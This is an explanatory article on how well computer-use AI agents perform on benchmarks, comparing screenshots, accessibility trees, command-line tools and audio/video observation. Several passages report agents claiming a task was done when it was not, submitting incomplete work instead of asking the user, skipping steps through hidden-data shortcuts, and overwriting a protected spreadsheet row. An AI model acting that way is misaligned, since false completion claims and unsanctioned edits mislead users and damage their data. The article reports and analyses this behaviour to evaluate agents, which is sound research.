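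- AutomationBench tests business workflows. Fable 5 scored 17.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% in OpenAI's comparison. In Anthropic's table of November 2026, which Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, goes through, Fable 5.2 reached 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%.
- The Remote Labor Index uses jobs of the kind that clients give to freelancers. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on it, up from 17.9% for its predecessor.

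These tests have their own scoring rules, so their percentages can't substitute for a result on OSWorld 2.0. But they show that agents kept improving after September, and that the improvement isn't limited to the tasks in any one benchmark.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

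### Scoring faults

A script that checks finished work can accept wrong results or reject correct ones. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a script that checks only the places along the way would accept a driving route. A script may also reject a correct document over a harmless formatting difference. The researchers searched for both kinds of error by hand, with tests written by coding agents, and by examining what strong models did. A language model answered a yes-or-no checklist for results that no script could judge, such as the look of an edited picture or the tone of an email. These judgments make up 11.5% of the total score.

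An agent may also take a shortcut by reading or changing an application's hidden data, which skips the step that the task was meant to test but still earns credit because the final state is correct. A user who only wants a form filled in may not mind, unless the shortcut breaks something. But the result would mislead anyone using the benchmark to find out which tasks require sight, because the agent passed a visual task without doing the visual part. The researchers therefore marked such cases as untested in their failure analysis.

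Press reports often confuse the two measures. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) describes the 73% of an agent called Sai as a success rate and infers that Sai could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human help. It compares this with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a partial score. If Sai's figure is also partial, the inference fails. In Snorkel's run, Sol earned almost the same partial score but finished only 27% of the tasks.

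### Why agents fail long tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* examines records of the June runs to find where the work went wrong. It reports that agents could generally operate the interface and write code, but had trouble maintaining an accurate picture of the whole task over hundreds of steps.

Some agents dropped requirements that the instructions had stated plainly, such as a file format or a naming rule. Others missed changes to the instructions during the task. In a purchase-order task, a chat message replaces an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and a further message then changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents kept following the old rules. A better image of the current window would not have helped, because they needed to go back to the chat, which they could have opened.

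Agents also guessed instead of asking for missing information. In one task, an application for a visa document lacked evidence of the applicant's finances, and the weaker agents submitted it incomplete when they could have asked the simulated user for the evidence. A person new to the job would probably have asked.

Agents also treated submission as proof of success. One agent read the rules on account codes, compared the bank charges and submitted an expense report with wrong fields and missing documents. Across the models, recovering from errors and repairing them made up less than 7% of the agents' activity. Even when an agent noticed a problem, it often did not change its plan.

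Forgetting makes these problems worse. Many agents keep what they have learned only in their compressed reasoning, so a detail from step 20 may be gone by step 300. In the expense task, for example, the agent lost track of exact amounts and attachments as it moved between applications.

Newer systems address some of these faults. According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and lost track of the original request, whereas GPT-6 Astra adds the new requirement to the old ones. In OpenAI's Codex software, Astra can also keep notes when its working memory fills up, and search its earlier messages and tool results for details missing from the notes. These improvements come from changes to the software around the model as much as to the model itself, and don't involve better vision or a body.

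### The arithmetic of long tasks

Yang and colleagues' point that small losses accumulate over many steps applies to mistakes of every kind. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, an agent that gets each of n steps right with probability p completes the task with probability

P = p<sup>n</sup>

For 300 steps at 99% reliability, this gives a success rate of 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. At 99.9%, it gives about 74%. That improvement would look minor on a test of single clicks, but over 300 steps it turns an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. To succeed half the time, the agent would need a reliability of about 99.77% per step.

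In the June results, too, agents completed a smaller share of the longer workflows. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the models compared by length completed any of the longest. Length may not explain the whole decline, because long workflows also tend to have more sources to reconcile.

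The formula is too pessimistic about an agent that can correct itself. Let r be the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs before they do harm. If p is 99%, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.01 × (1 − r), so

P = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))<sup>n</sup>

An agent that repairs half of its errors completes about 22% of 300-step tasks. One that repairs nine out of ten completes about 74%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Checking can therefore raise the completion rate as much as a large gain in accuracy, yet agents devote only a small share of their activity to repair, which appears to be a serious omission. The calculation assumes that every error is reversible, like a wrong number in a draft, but an agent can't recall an email that someone has already read.

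Errors are also rarely independent, and clustered errors cause fewer tasks to fail than the same number spread evenly. For example, an agent might attempt ten tasks of 300 steps each, make no mistakes in nine of them, and get 30 steps wrong in the tenth because it misunderstood one rule. With 30 errors in 3,000 steps, its reliability is 99% per step. The first formula predicts that it would complete 5% of the tasks, but it completed 90%.

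But clustered errors are harder to remove by trying again. On OSWorld-Verified, an agent from the company Simular completed 62.6% of tasks with GPT-5 in a single attempt. With ten attempts to choose from, it completed 69.9%, according to the official record that Yutori reproduces. If the attempts had been independent and the agent had always recognised a correct one, it would have completed 1 − 0.374<sup>10</sup>, or more than 99.9%. Some of the shortfall must come from choosing badly, and much of the rest probably comes from tasks on which the agent fails in the same way every time.

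The same difficulty applies to checking. A model that misreads "Thursday" as "Tuesday" in a blurred image may well do so again when it looks at the same image to confirm the date. Reading the calendar file would be a better check because it does not depend on the image. An agent with more than one channel can use the second to test the first, even on tasks that either channel could handle alone.

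### Remaining errors of sight

Current models are much better at finding controls than those of a year or two ago, but they still make mistakes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well models locate controls in professional software. Under the first formula, an agent with a 7% chance of missing each button would almost never get through 300 clicks. Agents can get through that many because most buttons are easier to find than those in the test, and because a missed click usually leaves the screen visibly unchanged, so they can try again.

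Tasks that people find easy can be hard for agents. Of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the models in June and 44% were hard, judged by the models' average partial scores. *OSWorld 2.0* traces many of these cases to perception. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the page. The agent sees the advertisement's close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. The agent recognised the button correctly but acted on an outdated screenshot, which is a timing problem that sharper vision cannot fix.

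Agents fail in a different way when a task requires exact dimensions or timing. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing in the design program FreeCAD. The result looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions. In video editing, agents inferred the intended cuts from a few still frames and got the timing of the transitions wrong. Agents could do better by reading coordinates from the model of the bracket or comparing timestamps in the editing file. A person would also use the program's measuring tools, because a tenth of a millimetre is too small to judge by eye on a screen.

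### Screen or code

All the models in the June runs received images, yet GPT-5.5 did most of its work through code and files. Across the models studied, 27.4% of actions were clicks and 24.7% were terminal commands. Claude Opus 4.7 used the graphical interface far more than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had higher partial scores on visual precision (51.2% against 43.9%) and media editing (47.0% against 44.0%). An agent can evidently rely heavily on code and still do visual work, at least when it can also look at the result.

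Each habit led to a different mistake in the purchase-order task. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying data directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below. Opus worked through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed an approval recorded in another application. *OSWorld 2.0* describes the first approach as efficient but brittle when the task's rules appear only in the visible program. Working through the program lets the agent see those rules, but takes more steps, which gives the agent more chances to lose track of something else.

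MiniMax M3, which switched between the two approaches most often without settling on either, did worst. It scored zero on 45% of the tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. MiniMax M3 was also a weaker model, and each model was run only once, so the switching may have resulted from its failures more than it caused them.

The balance between screen and code also depends on the benchmark. Only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam name graphical software as the main tool, so a model could improve considerably on that test without getting any better at reading a screen. OSWorld 2.0 focuses on the graphical interface, but its agents were free to use code instead and often did. Their preference for code, which Salesforce's StateAct adopts as a design principle, does not show that they could have worked without images. GPT-5.5 could look at the screen whenever it needed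 to, and looking even a few times in a hundred steps may have given it information that no file contained.

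## Experiments comparing screenshots with text and code

An agent that types commands may outperform one that looks at the screen for reasons that have little to do with vision. Experiments comparing the two can mix the effects of what the model perceives, how it can act, and what the scaffold adds. Suppose one agent receives screenshots and clicks at pixel positions, while another receives the accessibility tree and presses buttons by reference number. If the second agent does better, the text may have given it clearer information about the program, or it may just have missed fewer clicks. If its scaffold also includes a helper that checks its work, the checking could explain the whole difference.

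To measure the value of sight alone, researchers would have to remove the images and keep the actions and the scaffold the same. The main comparisons published in 2026 each change at least two of these three at once. But they don't all change the same ones, so comparing their results rules out some explanations.

### The same tasks by screen and by command

Zhou and colleagues gave agents 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs, including the image editor GIMP, the sound editor Audacity, LibreOffice, Zoom and Chrome. For each task, screen agents and command-line agents received the same instructions and starting files, and the same scripts graded the final state. The instructions described only the desired result, such as three new audio tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth. The researchers removed tasks that made sense through only one of the interfaces and added others to balance the set.

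The screen agents received a screenshot at each step and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The rules barred them from opening a terminal or a script editor, even with the mouse. The command-line agents worked through CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for each program. They could use the shell to look for commands, inspect files and check results, but every change had to go through the ready-made commands, so they could not edit a document with their own Python code.

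This ban on free coding keeps general programming skill out of the comparison. It also removes much of a command line's usefulness, and many deployed agents have no such restriction. The results therefore apply to prepared commands and are weak evidence about agents that write their own code.

Three models attempted the tasks both ways, with these rates of binary success:

| Model | By screen | By prepared command |
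|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

Each model completed at least about twice as many tasks using the screen as using the command line. The scaffold differed slightly, because the command-line versions ran inside the coding tools Codex and Claude Code. The scores in the right-hand column are almost identical even though the models differ in strength, which suggests that something outside the models limited their scores.

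The best command-line agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 48.2%, eleven points below GPT-5.4 using the screen. It took about three minutes per task, while GPT-5.4 took more than seven and a half. The researchers did not run GPT-5.5 on the screen, so this comparison is between a newer model on the command line and an older one on the screen.

Zhou and colleagues went through the grading scripts one checkpoint at a time to find out how much of the deficit came from gaps in the commands. The original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints. Codex with GPT-5.5 repaired the faulty commands and wrote the missing ones until the set covered every checkpoint. When it attempted the tasks again, its success rate rose to 69.3%, ten percentage points above the best screen agent.

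The commands were repaired with knowledge of the test tasks, so the researchers treat 69.3% as an upper bound and don't assume that the repaired commands would work as well on new tasks. But the command-line agent had no screenshots before or after the repair, so its 21-point gain came from the better commands and not from seeing the screen. A set of commands only helps with the tasks it covers, and someone has to build it for each program, whereas a screen agent can use whatever the program's designers put in the menus.

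Even when a command was available for every checkpoint, the agent failed 31% of the tasks, because it still had to choose the right commands and combine them.

### Which work suited which interface

The averages conceal large differences between types of work. GPT-5.4 was the best screen agent and GPT-5.5 the best command-line agent:

| Type of work | Screen | Original commands | Repaired commands |
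|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |

Agents without a picture of the screen did better at visual design, but many of these tasks were visual only in the sense that a person would do them by looking. One task was to draw a diagram of a computer cluster with twelve labelled shapes and at least nine connections. The grading script counted shapes, labels and connections, and did not assess whether the diagram looked good. In another task, every command-line agent produced a four-page diagram directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished.

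The audio tasks support the same point about hearing. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82% of them by screen, and it received only screenshots, so it edited the files without hearing them. In one task, the agents added four chapter labels to a short recording of narration. The user gave the titles and their order, and said that exact times did not matter. If the user had asked for each label to be placed where its chapter begins, an agent would have needed the sound or a transcript. The program used for a task is evidently a poor guide to which senses the task requires.

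The repair did not improve results on web tasks and seemed to worsen them on spreadsheet tasks. The percentages imply only 17 web tasks and 36 spreadsheet tasks, so the spreadsheet decline is a difference of two tasks and may be chance. The gap on web tasks is too wide to dismiss as chance, with 15 tasks completed by screen and six by command. A browser shows the intended steps visually, and the ready-made commands apparently offered no good equivalent.

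Zhou and colleagues also read 80 failed attempts by the best agent of each kind. Of the command-line failures, 94% came from commands that were missing, did not work as described, or left out something the agent needed to know. In one case, the FreeCAD command could not read the program's own file format, so the agent gave up on relabelling four objects. Another, rarer error was getting a program's default wrong. One agent had to add a sphere labelled "Planet" to a FreeCAD drawing. When a person adds a sphere from the menu in the graphical interface, FreeCAD gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the person then changes only the label. The instruction did not mention this default. The agent gave its object the internal name "Planet" and failed, because the grading script looked for "Sphere".

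The screen agent failed differently. In 61% of its failures it got the sequence of operations wrong or stopped too early, and in the other 39% it could not find the right control. One screen agent placed three labels correctly on a recording, went through the export dialog and declared the task finished, but the exported file did not exist, as checking the folder would have shown.

To test whether telling the agent where everything was would help, the researchers rewrote 176 tasks to include menu paths and step-by-step directions. GPT-5.4 became about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. Not knowing the menus had slowed it down, but most of its failures had other causes.

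### Code first, with a screen specialist

The ban on free coding leaves open what happens when a strong model can write any code and also use screenshots when it needs them. Yang and colleagues built StateAct to work this way because, they argue, a screenshot can omit the part of the program state that matters. Its main agent has a shell, Python and a file editor, but no mouse and no live view of the screen. It delegates browser work to a helper that reads pages as structured text. For steps it cannot do through code, such as dragging a selection across a canvas, it calls a specialist that works from screenshots. In one calendar task, the main agent wrote the calendar file directly and called the specialist only to look at the result in the calendar program.

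The researchers ran StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long workflows of *OSWorld 2.0* and compared it with the same model in the benchmark's standard screenshot scaffold. They also removed parts of StateAct to see what each contributed.

| Configuration | Binary success | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screenshot agent | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| StateAct without its final check | 23.1% | 57.5% |
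| StateAct without its plan and memory management | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Main agent operates the screen itself, no specialist | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Shell only | 15.7% | 45.9% |

StateAct cost about $7.80 per task, compared with roughly $72 for the screenshot agent. It took more turns (155 compared with 103) but generated fewer than half as many tokens. Its gain in binary success was about seven tasks out of 108, which could be partly luck, but the ninefold difference in cost is too large to be explained by chance.

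The main agent called the screen specialist on only 28 of the 108 tasks, and these calls made up 1.1% of its steps. This percentage understates the use of vision, because each call set off a series of screen operations. When those are counted, the specialist accounted for about 11% of all the model's turns.

The shell-only agent fell nine points short of the screenshot agent's partial score, but its lack of vision may not explain the whole gap. The summary of StateAct describes it as a code-only variant without the screen specialist, yet it also lacked every other helper and the final check, which alone was worth about four points. *OSWorld 2.0* relies heavily on websites, and without the browser helper the agent had to reach them from a bare shell. StateAct's main agent could also open image files with a viewing tool, so it may still have seen images on the 80 tasks where it never called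 the specialist.

The shell-only run shows that a bare shell is not enough for this benchmark. To measure the effect of the images, someone would have to run the complete StateAct, with its browser helper and final check, and disable only the specialist and the image viewer.

In a closer test, Yang and colleagues kept Claude Opus 4.8 as the main agent but replaced the specialist with SFR-CUA, a much smaller model that scores only 7.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* by itself. This made little difference on four other benchmarks with shorter tasks or mobile apps. On OSWorld-Verified, for instance, the partial score went from 81.9% to 81.1%. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the partial score fell from 61.6% to 43.2%, slightly below the shell-only agent's, although the agent with SFR-CUA still finished a few more tasks.

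So the quality of an agent's vision can matter a great deal even when the agent seldom uses it. The size of the drop is a little puzzling, because if the weaker specialist had affected only 28 tasks, each would have lost 71 points on average. The main agent may have called the specialist more often, perhaps because the specialist kept failing, or the specialist may have done damage that was never repaired.

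StateAct completed 78.4% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified, and the screenshot agent completed 77.3%. This fits the prediction that access to program state helps more as tasks get longer. The prediction about types of task has weaker support. StateAct did relatively well where code can check the state and less well on media editing, but this comparison uses other models because there are no scores by task type for Opus 4.8 in the standard scaffold.

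### A final check that passed most errors

When StateAct's main agent declares a task finished, a separate agent does a final check. This agent gets the user's instruction and access to the machine, but no record of what the main agent did or why, so a plausible account of the work cannot influence its judgment. It is supposed to inspect the saved result without editing it. If it finds a fault, it sends the main agent back to fix it, for up to three rounds.

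The check is good at finding work that is missing or in the wrong place. In one calendar import, the downloaded file contained all 14 events but the calendar itself had only eight, and the check noticed. It was much worse at finding wrong answers. After any corrections, its final verdicts compare with the benchmark's own grading as follows:

| Verdict | Completely correct | Imperfect |
|---|---|---|
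| Passed | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |

Three more imperfect results never reached the check. The check passed 68 of the 76 results it examined. Users could therefore learn almost nothing from a pass, since 29% of the passed results were completely correct, compared with 28% of all those examined. Rejections were far more informative, since eight out of nine were justified.

The table leaves out errors that the check caught early enough for the main agent to correct. The check sent 28 tasks back at least once, and six of these ended in complete success. In one of the six, it looked up the status of 40 sales leads again and found that the main agent had taken one status from an outdated record.

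Yang and colleagues attribute the misses to a shared interpretation. If the main agent has misunderstood a rule, a checker that reads the same rule in the same document is likely to misunderstand it in the same way. The checker doesn't share the main agent's memory, but it does share its sources and habits of reasoning. This limits the benefit of checking one channel against another, which can reveal that the agent misread a date but not that it chose the wrong meeting.

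The researchers assigned a main cause to each of the 79 imperfect results. They attributed 38 to reasoning errors, such as a misread instruction or a wrong value, and 14 to faults that the final check should have caught. Another 22 came from tasks that needed sound, video or real-time interaction that the agent could not manage, or that had ambiguous instructions. They left five unclassified. They conclude that the main obstacle has moved from perception to reasoning. That is plausible for StateAct, which avoids the screen wherever it can, but it would be a mistake to apply the same proportions to an agent that has to read everything from screenshots.

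### Adding text to the screenshot

Long tasks mix perception with planning and memory. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the planning and memory by testing single controls on web pages, such as date pickers, sliders and filterable tables. In a typical task, the page shows three similar small tables, and the agent must filter the one called Invoices for late payments in euros, then press that table's Apply button. The benchmark has 2,910 tasks covering 97 kinds of control. A person needs under three steps and about five seconds per task on average, and the agents could take up to 20 steps.

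The researchers gave the same tasks to the models in four modes:

- **Pixel:** the model receives only a screenshot and acts by giving coordinates.
- **Set-of-Marks:** the screenshot has a number drawn on each control, and the model acts by choosing a number.
- **Accessibility tree:** the model receives the screenshot and the tree as text, and acts by naming an element.
- **Browser-Use:** a separate scaffold supplies screenshots, text from the DOM and more tools. It allows up to four actions per turn, and so up to 80 in all.

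The accessibility-tree mode includes the screenshot, so the benchmark compares a picture alone with a picture plus text and an easier way to click, rather than text with pictures. All the modes except Browser-Use ran in the same scaffold, so the scaffold cannot explain the differences among those modes.

The *Model Comparison* on ComponentBench's website overstates the advantage of the tree. It gives average success rates of 60.2% in pixel mode and 81.3% with the tree, a gap of 21 points. But the pixel average includes UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model that the researchers tested only in pixel mode, where it completed 12.6% of the tasks. For the six models tested in both modes, the pixel average is 68.2% and the gap is about 13 points.

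Even 13 points describes hardly any of the models:

| Model | Pixel | Screenshot and tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 83.1% | +34.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 77.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 77.7% | +14.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 89.6% | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 79.1% | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 81.5% | −2.3 |

All six models score between 77% and 90% with the tree, and between 49% and 85% without it. The text seems to help models that are poor at locating controls on the screen, so models that already do this well gain little from it. For example, GPT-5.4 mini scores 28 points higher than the older GPT-5 mini from screenshots alone, but slightly lower with the tree.

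The numbered marks follow a similar pattern, raising GPT-5 mini's success rate by almost 30 points over plain screenshots but lowering GPT-5.4's by about seven. The numbers presumably clutter the page for a model that can find the button without them.

Clutter can reverse the result even for a strong model. GPT-5.4 scored 4.5 points higher from pixels alone than with the tree on uncluttered pages, but almost ten points lower on moderately cluttered ones. Across all the models, moderate clutter lowered scores by 14 points in pixel mode and by almost nothing with the tree. Many office programs are closer to the cluttered pages, so the tree may help more with office work than GPT-5.4's average suggests.

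Some of the differences come from the actions available in each mode rather than from perception. Browser-Use was the best mode for text and code editors, where it averaged 84% against 46% for pixels. It was the worst for dragging and dropping, at 30%, compared with 57% for pixels and 72% with the tree. It had enough information about the page, but its actions worked on page elements and could not reproduce a real mouse drag, which a task such as rearranging cards on a planning board requires.

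Guan and colleagues also classified 8,864 failed attempts in the other modes. Only 11% happened mainly because the agent missed the target or picked the wrong copy of it. In about a fifth, the agent found the right slider or meter but could not set it to the right value, and in another fifth it lost something temporary, such as an open menu or a text selection. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter to 42% on a bar about 100 pixels wide, and after 20 steps it had reached 28%. An agent that gets one screenshot per action sees the value only after it has let go, whereas a person can watch the value change while dragging and let go at the right moment.

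The benchmark probably favours the tree somewhat, because most of its pages use three well-maintained libraries of web controls, and custom-built office software may have worse labels. The researchers also note that they didn't run the GPT models through OpenAI's own computer-use tools, so the pixel scores may be too low. They tested their strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, only with pixels and only on a harder set of 912 tasks. It completed 65.4% of them, the best pixel result on that set, but we don't know whether the tree would have helped.

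### From text to screenshots since 2024

When Xie and colleagues compared inputs on the original OSWorld in 2024, text was clearly the better choice for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V with images) | 12.2% | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |

These runs test perception more directly than most of the later ones, because the agents clicked at coordinates whichever input they had. For the OpenAI models, replacing the screenshot with text more than doubled the success rate, and adding the screenshot back did not change it. One would expect this result from models that read images badly, but the tree also listed positions that the agents would otherwise have had to estimate.

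Xie and colleagues nevertheless thought that screenshots alone should be the best configuration in the long run. Some programs have no usable tree, and an agent that watches a computer through an external display cannot get one. The scores that screenshot agents now reach on the revised benchmark support this prediction.

Smaller models that people can run on their own machines still do clearly better with text than with screenshots. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, tested the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 OSWorld tasks, with two attempts at each. It completed 7.0% from screenshots and 15.6% from the accessibility tree. When the researchers reorganised the tree and cut its text to about a fifth of the original length, the model completed 20.7%.

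Their example of a cookie notice on an airline's website shows why reorganising the text helped. Given the screenshot, the model recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong places. Given the ordinary tree, it tried to fill in the flight search behind the notice, because the tree listed both at the same level and did not indicate which was in front. The reorganised version put the notice under its own heading, and the model dealt with it before continuing. An accurate text description can therefore omit information that is obvious on the screen.

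Newer benchmarks use screenshots as the normal input. *OS-Omni* (2026) covers long workflows on several operating systems. It also allows runs with the tree alone or with both inputs, but only for alternative protocols, debugging and controlled comparisons. A tree-only run with one of the strongest current models would be valuable, because most recent evidence in favour of text comes from models with weak vision or from set-ups that also include a screenshot.

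### Vision-first and text-first design

Sager and colleagues recommend that agents use vision first. They argue that text descriptions depend on labels that programmers may omit or use inconsistently, so an agent trained on them may learn shortcuts that fail in other programs. For example, one form might call a field `email-sender` and another might leave it unnamed, but the two forms would probably look much the same on the screen because designers follow common conventions. The problem is worse on the desktop than on the web because older Windows programs often have poor or incomplete element lists.

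Their evidence is weaker than their argument. On MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial web tasks with unusually tidy code, one agent's performance fell by 75% when researchers removed its text. On Mind2Web, which uses real websites, text-based agents succeeded less than 10% of the time, while an image-based agent built on GPT-4V reached up to 38%. But those agents also used different models. According to the survey, the GPT-4V agent's score rose from 12% to 36% when people judged it on live websites instead of comparing its actions with a recording. If the text-based agents' scores came from recordings, the scoring method could account for most of the gap.

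The survey covers papers only up to 2024. The progress of screenshot agents since then supports its recommendation better than the studies it cites do.

Liu and colleagues take the opposite starting point with Tactile, a set of tools for controlling Mac programs. Tactile first looks for a control in the accessibility data. If that fails, it uses text recognition to find a visible label and clicks there. It uses visual control for the rest, including video timelines, remote desktops and icons without names. It can also use a word recognised on the screen to confirm a button's name in the accessibility data.

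With Tactile, Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks within 100 steps, up from 41.1% without it. The gain was ten percentage points on tasks where the important controls had useful labels, and between five and six points where they did not. The relative gains were nearly equal, at 22% and 20%, because the tasks with poor labels started from a lower base. Liu and colleagues take the larger percentage-point gain as a sign that the labels explain the improvement, but text recognition and checking after each action may have contributed as much as the accessibility data.

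They also report gains for four agents on a smaller set of 96 tasks, but these figures deserve less weight. For each task, the score "with Tactile" is the best result from three settings, one of which did not use Tactile. So this score can never be lower than the score without Tactile, and even a useless tool would probably raise it a little by giving the agent extra attempts.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because neither side proposes an agent that never sees the screen. Sager and colleagues want agents that will work in any program a person can use, including those with no labels. Liu and colleagues want to use good labels where they exist and keep vision for everything else.

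Whether to use the screenshot or the accessibility tree first depends on the model and the program. A model like GPT-5 mini should start with the tree wherever there is one. In Guan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 did slightly better from the screenshot alone and was also quicker, taking 23 seconds per completed task against 32 with the tree, so a scaffold that always consults the tree first wastes time on easy pages. On a crowded page, however, the same model needed the text, and a scaffold that never consults the tree will click the wrong things on such pages.

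## Experiments with sound and moving images

An agent usually gets one observation per action, whether it works from screenshots or text. Li and Shi put the interval between observations at three to five seconds, during which the model answers, the computer carries out the action and the scaffold waits for the page to respond. A notification that stays up for two seconds can appear and vanish in that time. A video advances by about a hundred frames, and the agent receives only one of them. Screenshots don't record sound, so the agent misses all speech, however often it takes them.

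Better vision doesn't help, and neither does keeping more old screenshots, because they were also taken just after an action. The usual desktop benchmarks hardly test this problem, although a few OSWorld 2.0 tasks change while the agent is working.

### Watching and listening between actions

Li and Shi's remedy is the Agent-Computer Observation Interface, a layer of software between the computer and an existing model. It records the screen and the sound while the model is busy and passes on the results as images and text, so nobody has to retrain the model. It works in three steps:

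1. The interface samples the screen about three times a second. If fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed since the last frame it kept, it discards the sample. Up to five of the remaining frames go to the model along with the next screenshot.
2. It measures the loudness of the computer's audio. When the volume passes a threshold, Whisper transcribes the newest stretch, typically 3.5 seconds or eight to nine words. Such a stretch nearly always begins in the middle of a sentence, so the transcriber also receives the 3.5 seconds before it.
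3. In the same reply in which it chooses an action, the model writes a short description of whatever is new. The scaffold later deletes old images to save space but keeps the descriptions and transcripts, so the model can still read at step 10 what a slide contained at step 2.

The interface adds no frames or transcripts when the page is still and silent. This was the case in about 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's steps with the interface, even on tasks full of movement and speech.

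Li and Shi show the parts working together in an example where a speaker at a meeting moves a launch date. The page shows meeting slides and a field for the new date. An ordinary screenshot agent receives the same slide every time and chooses to wait. After 15 waits and 51 seconds, it runs out of steps without having typed anything.

With the interface, the model also begins by waiting. It receives a transcript of the speaker introducing the team and makes a note that the slide lists six members. In the next 3.5 seconds, the speaker says the launch has moved to April 28th. The slide has not changed, so the interface adds no frames. The model has the new transcript, its earlier note and one screenshot, and it fills in the date on its second step, after 26 seconds. Li and Shi picked this case to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show the typical size of the effect.

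The model that acts reads "April 28th" in Whisper's transcript instead of hearing the meeting. The experiments with this interface therefore test whether an agent needs access to what people say, not whether the language model itself needs to hear it.

### Results on DynaCU-Bench

To measure the effect, Li and Shi built DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks in ten families. Scripts grade 93 of them by checking the final page, and a language model judges all or part of the other seven. An agent has at most 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38 tasks from screenshots and 82 with the full interface. The table also includes two intermediate versions, one without the written descriptions and one in which the model wrote descriptions that the scaffold immediately discarded.

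| Family (10 tasks each) | Screenshots | Frames and transcripts, no descriptions | Descriptions written, then discarded | Full interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Meetings | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Phone calls | 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Spoken interviews | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Screen recordings | 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Rotating page content | 4 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Live dashboards | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
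| Vanishing messages | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Shared documents | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Games | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 38 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Perception accounts for only part of the 44-point gain. The interface also reorganises the model's input, mainly by adding a text list of the buttons and fields on the page. When Li and Shi supplied this better-structured input but switched off the frames, the sound and the descriptions, Claude completed 57 tasks, which attributes 19 points to the structure and 25 to the added perception. The 19 points fit the earlier finding that text about a page's controls helps many models act on it. The list helped even on 50 tasks whose pages never changed, where Claude went from 43 to 50 with almost no extra frames.

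Other models varied a good deal:

| Model | Screenshots | Better-structured input only | Full interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 57 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 46 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 48 | 57 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 34 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 29 | 45 |
| Fara-7B | 17 | 21 | 34 |

Fara-7B, the smallest of these models, gained mostly on easy tasks, which suggests that it often received the fact it needed but couldn't use it. GPT-5.4 initially scored the same as Claude but ended 25 points lower. Its podcast score rose only from 0 to 3, so a transcript did not guarantee success even for a strong model.

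Scores on games fell from 5 to 2 for Claude, from 5 to 3 for GPT-5.4 and from 2 to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, but no model in the full breakdown improved. The likely reason is delay, since Claude took about 12 seconds per task to process the frames and sound, compared with 2.5 seconds for plain screenshots. The delay mattered less on other tasks because Claude needed fewer than half as many steps as with screenshots. The cost of 100 tasks fell from $2.72 to $1.35.

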